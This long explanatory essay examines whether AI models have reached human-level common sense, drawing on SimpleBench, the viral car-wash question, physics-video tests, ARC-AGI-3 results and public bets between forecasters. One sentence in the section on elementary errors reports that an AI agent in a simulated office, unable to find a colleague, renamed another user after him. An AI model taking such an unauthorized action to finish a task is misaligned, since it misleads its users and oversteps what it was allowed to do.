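The human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions. An early Simple Bench page put people's scores at 90% or more. If individual scores typically differ from the mean by ten points, chance could easily move the average of nine people by three points, which is more than Claude Fable's shortfall. If the standard is the average human score, Claude Fable and people are roughly level.

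Claude Fable still misses about 39 of the 213 questions. A worst-case verdict depends on whether people miss the same questions, which the overall scores don't show. The instruction to give "the most realistic answer" also helps the models a little, because it is a useful hint in a test full of tricks.

### The car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News.

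Four days after the post, the software company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which 42 of the 53 models chose "walk" on a single run. He then asked each model ten times. Only five gave the correct answer, "drive", every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and, oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did.

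Some of the models' reasoning was stranger than their answers. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first run, but its only reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it used the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

The instructions that accompany a question can determine whether a model answers it correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. When the same text was included in two longer prompts from a working product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

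Opper has since run informal polls on the question. In one, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. These polls mix small, cheap models with strong ones, so they are a poor guide to the best systems. There appear to be no published repeat runs from late 2026 for those systems.

### The argument from elementary errors

*AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, a January 2025 essay, argues that such errors reflect a basic problem, which is that language models have no robust understanding of the physical world. It was written by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who has also bet money on the limits of AI. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and mixed up the upswing and downswing of a pendulum. The essay also describes an AI agent in a simulated office that could not find the colleague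 it needed to message, so it renamed another user after him.

Roughly, they argue that someone who pictures the Earth, the Moon and the astronaut can see that the Moon is in the way. The picture is a simple world model, an internal representation of things and how they behave, and it works just as well for questions nobody has asked before. They conclude that a system that answers hard questions about orbits but fails this one is probably not using such a model. Marcus and Davis accept that newer systems no longer make the mistakes they found in GPT-3 in 2020. But they write that "examples keep rolling in" because nobody has found a robust solution, and they doubt that more data will produce one.

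An error is doubtful evidence that an AI lacks a world model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, responding to an earlier version of this argument, Scott Alexander wrote that people don't have tidy world models either. They have messy habits of thought that approximate one when things go well. On that view, a silly answer shows that the approximation failed this time, and the important question is how often and how badly it fails.

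Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a clever way to look more closely. They took seven open-weight models and measured each one's preference for walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score s means the model prefers walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, s should start positive and fall as the distance d grows. For a trip to have the car washed, s should be negative at every distance, because the car has to be there.

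The two curves had nearly the same shape, but the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models preferred walking for short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the need for the car did affect the models' answers, but only as one factor weighed against distance, when it should have decided them. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop ten metres away. These results fit Marcus and Davis's account fairly well, though all seven models are far weaker than the leading ones.

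Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests, each with an impossible step hidden among numbers and practical details, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. For cases in which four models had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, they asked again without the distracting task. The models gave sound answers more than 90% of the time.

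That is less surprising than it sounds, because the models' answers in those cases had already shown knowledge of the problem. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the exercise for cases in which a model missed the problem entirely, which made up 31% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models. But a leading model has very likely learned that water runs through holes, so it more likely failed to notice that the fact matters. Brachman and Levesque count such noticing as a large part of common sense. Marcus and Davis can therefore be right that these errors show a lack of common sense even if the models have the knowledge.

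### Questions chosen because models fail them

Wu and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong. They tried each draft on a strong model, kept the versions it failed, and rewrote the versions it passed so that the trap was better hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of the final questions, and eight of the twelve models did so in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues say that these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also didn't test any people, who would probably do badly too on questions selected in the same way for the mistakes that people make.

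Li and colleagues' second test, CORE-100, largely avoids the problem. They selected 100 everyday scenarios because human raters agreed on the answers, and fixed the wording before showing any to a model. The five strongest models missed the hidden condition in at most 4% of their answers. This result is much more favorable to the models than their results on the trap questions, and it is probably fairer.

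The objection that trap questions are chosen unfairly works against anyone who cites them to show that models blunder constantly. It does little against the worst-case standard, which concerns only whether elementary failures exist. A weak point in a bridge is still there even if an engineer went looking for it.

### People miss trick questions too

Psychologists have long asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The error resembles the car-wash error in that the answer comes from a familiar pattern before the relevant fact gets any attention.

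People also miss the car-wash question. The data company Rapidata asked it to 10,000 people for Wunderlich's article, giving them two buttons and no further context, and only 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the wrong answers, though some people were surely not trying. For random clicking to account for all the errors, 57% of the sample would have had to click at random.

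The most famous elementary failure of 2026 may not count under the worst-case standard, because too many people make the same mistake. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, about as often as individual people did. A majority vote of the same people would score 100%, so the human baseline depends on whether answers are counted individually or by majority vote, as it does with HellaSwag.

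The human rate seems to depend heavily on effort. Li and colleagues trained their raters and paid them $35 an hour, and the raters chose the right action in 96.5% of the cases with a hidden condition. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep in the test. But it suggests that people who stop to think rarely make this kind of mistake. Wunderlich's models had to write out their reasoning, and many still chose "walk". People who set off for a car wash on foot would also soon notice that they had left the car behind, while a chatbot usually has no such chance to catch its mistake.

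### Patched questions and general gains

A third defence is that the failures don't last. The leading models get a question wrong, and a year later their successors answer it easily. But the successors may have been trained on that question without improving at everyday reasoning in general. As with the Winograd schemas, testing models on rewritten versions of the question helps to show which has happened.

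The successes in Wunderlich's test probably did not come from training on the question, because he published his results within four days of the original post. Any later result on the original wording is suspect, because developers could have trained models on it by then.

CORE-100 includes scenarios with the same structure as the car wash, in which some object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6, which had chosen "drive" ten times out of ten for Wunderlich, made almost no errors in the 100 scenarios when a hidden condition applied, so its ability is not limited to car washes. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers to the questions about objects were correct. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues used the model versions available in July 2026, five months after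 the car-wash question spread.

A correct answer can also come from a crude habit. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever someone asks about walking or driving will pass the car-wash test without thinking about the car. Li and colleagues therefore paired each scenario with a version in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can easily carry. A model that understands the situation should change its answer. These are some of the results, in percent, with the last column calculated from unrounded figures:

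| | Chose the more demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

All ten models were more likely to take a needless precaution than to miss a necessary one, so part of their apparent success is excessive caution. But caution alone would give a model a difference of zero, and the best models' differences are close to those of the human raters.

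Wu and colleagues' questions were also new to the models, and newer models did not always score higher than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT improved from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, while the older R1 scored 23.8%.

V4 Pro came first on CORE-100 but near the bottom on Wu and colleagues' test. The likely reason is that CORE-100 offers the sensible action as one of two options. Wu and colleagues' requests are worded as if an impossible plan would work, so the model has to object unprompted, and many models apparently help when they should object.

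SimpleBench is still the broadest evidence of a general gain. Its top score rose from about 42% to 82% in roughly two years, and its questions are mostly private, so patching a few viral examples could not have produced the rise. Marcus and Davis were right that new failures would keep appearing, but failures have become rarer and harder to find, which their essay gives little reason to expect.

### A threshold with no finishing line

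Even a very good model would have trouble passing a test that allows no failures. Suppose it gets only one elementary question in 10,000 wrong. A researcher who tries 100 questions has about a 1% chance of finding an error. If 50,000 users each try a different question, the chance that at least one of them finds an error is over 99% (1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup>), and that user's screenshot is the one people see. No person could pass such a test either. A single wrong answer fails the model, and it can never answer enough questions correctly to pass, because someone can always write another.

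*Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, resolves YES if, by the end of 2026, people know of at least one task that most humans can solve and no language model can. It resolves NO once it is clear that at least one model released in 2026 can solve any task that most humans can.

The rules are fairly generous to both sides. A task must test reasoning, need only pen and paper, and take less than 15 minutes to understand. Tasks that need specialist knowledge, human senses or more than primary-school training don't count. Most literate people aged 12 to 70 should be able to do the task after an hour's training with an expert. Models may have the best prompt anyone can find, but no internet access or code.

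The price was 66% for YES in July 2025 and 64% that September. With about 35 traders, the market was never a very informative forecast, and it predates the strongest models. The commenters' suggestions were modest. One reported that ChatGPT had found two s's in "Blessings", which has three. Another asked about keeping a password secret, which the market's creator ruled out because it tests gullibility. The same creator's earlier Manifold market, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, covered the end of 2024 and stood at 95%. People there had proposed noughts and crosses, long multiplication and easy sudokus.

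Participants in the earlier discussion also disagreed about what solving a task means. The creator said that a model would pass if it solved three problems out of five. A trader objected that his company needed 99% accuracy to interpret date ranges, and that models managed 80% at best. A model could easily meet the creator's standard and fail the trader's. Another commenter was reluctant to trade because the creator, who would decide the result, had bet on NO.

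The car-wash question would not count under the three-in-five rule with the best available prompt, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 out of 100 with the right prompt. None of the other proposed tasks looks likely to be too hard for every top model at the end of 2026 either, so NO seems more likely than the 2025 prices implied. But the wording doesn't cover the case where one model fails at sudoku and another at multiplication. Neither condition would be met, because some model could do each task but no model could do them all, and the creator would have to use his judgement.

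Manifold's market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* was easier to settle. It tested Richard Ngo's prediction that, before 2026, models would beat people at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. The creator invited traders to submit counterexamples, judged them himself, and resolved the market NO in January 2026. If nobody had found a good counterexample, he would have had to decide how much searching was enough to resolve it YES.

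A fairer version would limit the search in advance to, say, 200 new questions and allow the model as many misses as a typical person makes. A model could meet that threshold, but only because the threshold permits a few elementary mistakes, which the strict worst-case standard was meant to rule out.

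## Tests without words: physical expectations and unfamiliar games

The questions in the Winograd schemas, HellaSwag and SimpleBench are all in words. Lemire doubted in 2016 that this was the right way to test common sense. He pointed out that many people are illiterate but still have common sense, so a test of language may measure something else.

The objection isn't very strong as it stands, because someone who can't read could answer Winograd's questions if another person read them aloud. Babies are a better example, since they have expectations about objects months before they understand a sentence. Language models, by contrast, have learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and most have never handled an object, so a written test may overstate their common sense.

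### Surprise as evidence

Psychologists can't ask a baby what will happen next, so they measure how long the baby looks. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up from the table and over backwards, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then they put a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it seemed to pass through the space the box occupied. The babies looked longer at the impossible event.

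Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. The longer looking suggests that the babies were surprised because they expected the hidden box to stay where it was and block the screen. Babies also look longer at things for other reasons, such as novelty. The experiment partly controlled for this, because the babies had already grown bored with the full swing. Psychologists still argue about how much they can infer about babies' knowledge from looking times.

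The method transfers to machines quite easily. A video prediction model receives the first part of a clip and predicts the rest, and researchers use the size of its error as a measure of surprise. If the model has learned that solid things block each other, its error should be larger when a ball rolls through a brick than when the ball bounces off.

DARPA built half of its Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018, around infant research. Teams were to build systems that learn from experience, aiming to match an 18-month-old's understanding of objects, agents and places. The other half paid for systems that would learn by reading the web and then answer everyday questions.

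An 18-month-old is an unusually concrete standard, since psychologists know roughly what children can do at that age. It is also a very low threshold compared with the common sense of an adult, or even a five-year-old. DARPA reasoned that later common sense grows out of these early abilities, so a machine without them would keep making strange mistakes.

DARPA does not appear to have announced that any system met the whole target. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić and colleagues, 2023), a study it funded, compared 11-month-olds with neural networks on animations in which simple shapes move towards objects. The infants expected a shape to keep pursuing the same object after the object had moved, and to take an efficient route when it could. The networks did not reproduce these expectations. They were small and had trained on similar animations, so the result is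 weak evidence about today's large models. Large language models soon overtook the half of the programme that relied on reading.

### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, is a harder test of the same kind. It has 1,416 short videos from a game engine and covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through one another.

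The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or carries straight on. Changing course is possible only when the brick is there, and carrying straight on is possible only when it isn't. A model therefore gains nothing by treating every change of course as impossible. The Winograd schemas use the same method, but change a word instead.

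People watched ten normal videos and then rated others from "completely implausible" to "very plausible". Chatbots that accept video answered a question about whether the events were plausible. For the models that predict video, the researchers measured surprise. These are some of the scores, in percent, with 50% as the chance level:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
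|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (predicts video) | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 (predicts video) | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B (predicts video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chatbot) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The gap between people and machines is very large, and if anything the main set understates it. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times and reported the best run. The human score, however, is a majority vote of three people. If their mistakes were independent, each would need to get only about 89% right to produce that score, which would still leave a gap of more than 30 points.

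It is less clear what the models lack. V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the original test but near chance on the new one, although the physics was the same. The new videos have more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Some of the predictive models process only 16 frames at a time, so the frames showing a ball before it was hidden may no longer be in the input when the model's prediction about it is tested. Such a model could fail because of its short memory, even if it had learned that balls are solid.

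All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading systems of late 2026 would probably score higher, but the near-chance results give little basis for estimating how much higher.

### Does common sense have to come from watching the world?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines must learn common sense from video or action. V-JEPA, which follows his approach, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the exact movement of each leaf.

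Part of his argument is about quantity. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by LeCun's estimate the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

or about as much data as the entire training text of a large language model. The comparison is striking but hard to interpret. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas people write things down because they think them worth saying. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, since a system can learn structure only from data with regularities in it.

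He also argued that text leaves out the obvious. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text.

That prediction failed quickly. By 2023, chatbots trained mostly on text easily answered the table question and many other written questions about physical situations. Text contains much more physics than LeCun thought, mostly by implication. For example, many people write about spilling coffee when someone bumped the desk, without stating that objects move with tables.

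Language models have also started to do reasonably well at physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a preview test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The report gives no human score. The results also don't show that training on text alone is enough for such tasks, because current models train on images too.

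Results on the original IntPhys are the best evidence for LeCun's view. V-JEPA, which learned from video without words, scored 98.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was trained on much of the internet, scored close to chance. So he seems to have been wrong that text can't teach physical common sense, but right that watching is a good way to acquire visual expectations. Watching can't be the only way to acquire common sense, because people born blind have it too, although they do learn from touch and movement. Lemire made much the same point about people who can't read.

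### Lemire's unexplained games

Lemire's own proposal tests what software does as well as what it expects. New video games come out every year, mostly without instructions, and people work out how to play them by trying things. Lemire suggested that software would have "an interesting form of common sense" if it could take a decent game from Apple's App Store and play it competently within minutes, without first playing it thousands of times. It would only need to play simple games as well as a five-year-old.

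The limit on practice matters because game-playing programs of that period learned by playing each game an enormous number of times. Lemire thought games were a fair test because people learn about the world by playing them, and because office work is "not all that different from a (bad) video game".

Nobody seems to have run his test as he described it, but the third version of the ARC puzzle benchmark comes close. François Chollet, who devised the series, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version as a set of 135 original games with no instructions and no stated goal. Twenty-five are public and the rest are private.

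The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes mouse clicks on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and the later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the tutorials.

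These games differ from App Store games mainly because their designers left out cultural knowledge. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys and flowers, and green never means "go". The designers assume only that players have what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and bounce, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things pursue goals. Spelke, one of the drawbridge experimenters, developed much of this theory, so the assumed knowledge is roughly what the infant tests set out to measure.

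### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, including the exploratory ones. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI finishes it in a actions, the level score is

(h/a)<sup>2</sup>

with a cap at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level. An unfinished level scores zero, and testers stop a run that reaches five times the baseline. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count.

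Later levels count for more. In a game of six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/21, or 29%. One that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, although it clearly learned more. For Lemire's purpose, which is playing competently, the second model did better. The total score is the average over all games, each capped at 100%.

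To set the baseline, the foundation brought nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten first-time players tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, close to Lemire's "within minutes".

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player took. ARC Prize replaced this with the median number of actions among players who completed the level because, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a lucky early choice could decide who came second in at least one game. The change raised scores by only about half a point.

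The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person could solve each game. In its results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, all ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end.

An ordinary person would therefore score far below 100%. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it describes the typical successful player, and different people may have succeeded at each game. The forum commenter momom2 called the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their statistics to produce it.

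The contrast overstates human performance, but the AI models' poor performance was real. A model that finished every level just inside the cutoff would still score about 4%, and the best model at launch scored 0.5%. The models of March 2026 were therefore failing to finish most levels, whatever the baseline.

### From 0.5% to 100%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had that best launch score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI attributed it to the official test setup, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

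OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run with two changes: the model kept its reasoning from move to move, and it summarised old material when its memory filled up. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had completed it. The foundation replied that it used one standard setup to keep comparisons fair.

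It later decided to report both figures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's September model 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with an adapted one that preserves its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for newer models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
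|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter put its score at 79% in November, and Faisal puts it at 81.2%.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Models now tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

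They still cost more than human players. The adapted run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games if the cost was spread evenly. A human player cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

### Which score should count

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the software around the model (the harness). This is partly right, since the same model scored 37 points lower without the adapted setup. But the software can't explain most of the rise since July. Essentially the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Its official scores were 7.8% on one private set and 13.3% on the public games, so tripling them would give 40% at most.

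The adapted setup also seems closer to the conditions in which people played. A person remembers what she was thinking one move ago, while the standard setup is like making her forget it and rely on notes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup at its lowest reasoning setting, but 62.7% with the standard setup at its highest. In the standard setup, the model mainly lacked continuity, and extra reasoning couldn't fully make up for that.

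The standard setup treats every company's model the same, and a truly general system should arguably cope with an awkward interface, so this setup is better for ranking models. The score from the adapted setup is more informative for a threshold that compares machines with people, because that setup gives the machine a kind of memory that every human player had.

Models can score much higher with software built for these particular games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The engineering is impressive, but some of the intelligence behind these results may be the engineers'. In an example from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, software from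 Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Specialised systems can now do well on little hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using a compressed open-source model, a single graphics card and no internet access. It had nine hours for the games and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules as it played. It would not count under a rule that admits only general-purpose systems, though that might not matter to an employer who wants to automate one kind of work.

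Specialised training could also have helped the leading models. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Google model used their colour code in its reasoning although the instructions never mentioned it. A developer could generate thousands of imitation games and train a model on them. This is harder because the private games were deliberately made different from the public ones. But half a year passed between the launch and GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained on.

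None of this matters much for Lemire's threshold, which was competent play at the level of a five-year-old. A model that finishes these games more efficiently than the typical successful adult has almost certainly passed that level, at least for turn-based games. Even the standard scores of late 2026 are probably high enough. The foundation tested no five-year-olds, but more than half of adult attempts fail, so small children are unlikely to do well.

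### Abstract games and the ordinary world

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player copes with new situations, but it leaves out nearly all of the everyday knowledge that common sense includes. A player could get a perfect score by working out unfamiliar rules through experiment, without knowing that a wet floor is slippery or that a guest shouldn't be served wine with a cockroach in it.

The human results support the same conclusion. Most of the people who got stuck presumably have common sense, so failing a game is poor evidence that a player lacks it. The games seem to measure a puzzle-solving ability that varies widely between people, whereas nearly everyone has common sense.

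The early scores may also partly reflect trouble with spatial grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the public games in short strings of text, and on these versions people lost the efficiency advantage they had on the originals. The match is imperfect because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

Still, the games provide evidence on Gary Marcus's claim that language models lack world models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for years. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

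His caution is reasonable. In these games the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Work in a kitchen has no set end, and much of the skill is noticing which of many facts matter. The foundation itself says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that GPT-6 Astra's success is not proof of general intelligence.

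Lemire's original version would be a better test of common sense in this respect, because commercial games are full of the everyday knowledge that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, such as that keys open doors, fire hurts and shopkeepers expect to be paid. Researchers have begun to collect human scores for games of this sort. For AI GameStore, a benchmark that adapts popular commercial games, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game, and *VISTA* (2026) uses the median score on each game as its human reference. As Lemire saw, such a test would need a steady supply of new games, because the internet is full of instructions for the old ones.

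## Task lists, bets and judges

Common sense covers much more than skill at unfamiliar games, so some forecasters set a broader threshold. They list tasks, state how many a machine must perform by a given date, and agree on who will judge the result. Without such terms, a claim about AI can be impossible to check. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

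### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. With Ernest Davis, he drew up five tasks and said that an AI would have to perform at least three of them to count as AGI:

1. Watch films and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
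3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other people raised the stake to $500,000 within days. Musk did not reply, so the two sides never had to agree on a judge.

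The first three tasks depend heavily on common sense. A cook in a strange kitchen, for example, has to guess which drawer holds the knives and notice that the milk has spoiled. But because three tasks were enough, Musk could have won with a system that wrote code, converted proofs and understood novels, even if it couldn't follow a film or cook.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet on a longer list of tasks in December 2024. If AI can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

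Marcus and Brundage sorted the tasks by the kind of person who can do them. The last column is a rough judgement and not part of the bet.

| Task | Who can do it | Depends on common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | ordinary adults | heavily |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | ordinary adults | heavily |
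| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | ordinary adults | partly |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | ordinary adults | heavily |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | experts | partly |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | experts | partly |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | the very best | partly |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | the very best | partly |
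| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | the very best | little |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | the very best | little |

The obituary task arguably belongs lower down, because an amendment requires the obituaries to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, which few ordinary adults could manage.

An AI that performs the first six tasks still needs two of the last four, which are the hardest, to reach the pass mark. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores forecasts about AI, described AI agents' writing as still poor in August. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, the AI has to perform every other task, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but the judges would have to decide whether any of those results shifted a paradigm.

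Marcus could therefore win even if machines had full human-level common sense. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him an 83% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the things on Marcus's earlier list before 2030. The deadlines differ by two years, but most of the gap probably comes from the bet's higher pass mark and its tasks involving prize-winning books, films and discoveries.

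### Where the common-sense tasks stand

Nobody appears to have published a test of the film task under the bet's conditions. In 2014, Marcus had set a similar challenge, to answer questions about any television programme or online video. In July 2025, he wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that AI had "of course not" solved it. One reader replied that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video, though he had no figures for its accuracy. Another pointed out that a fair test would need an unpublished script. A model could otherwise learn from forum posts why Walter White, the drug dealer in *Breaking Bad*, did what he did, without understanding the scenes.

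The leading models of late 2026 could probably answer most questions about the plot and characters of a new film. Whether they know when to laugh is harder to judge, because people watching the same film laugh at different lines. The task involving novels is easier for language models because everything they need is in the text. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 99% chance of success before 2030. AI has probably reached the level of an ordinary reader on this task, but the bet sets no error rate for "reliably".

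There is much more evidence on video games. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and in June Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in around 50 hours. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model's run through the three-dimensional puzzle game would have cost $571 at list prices.

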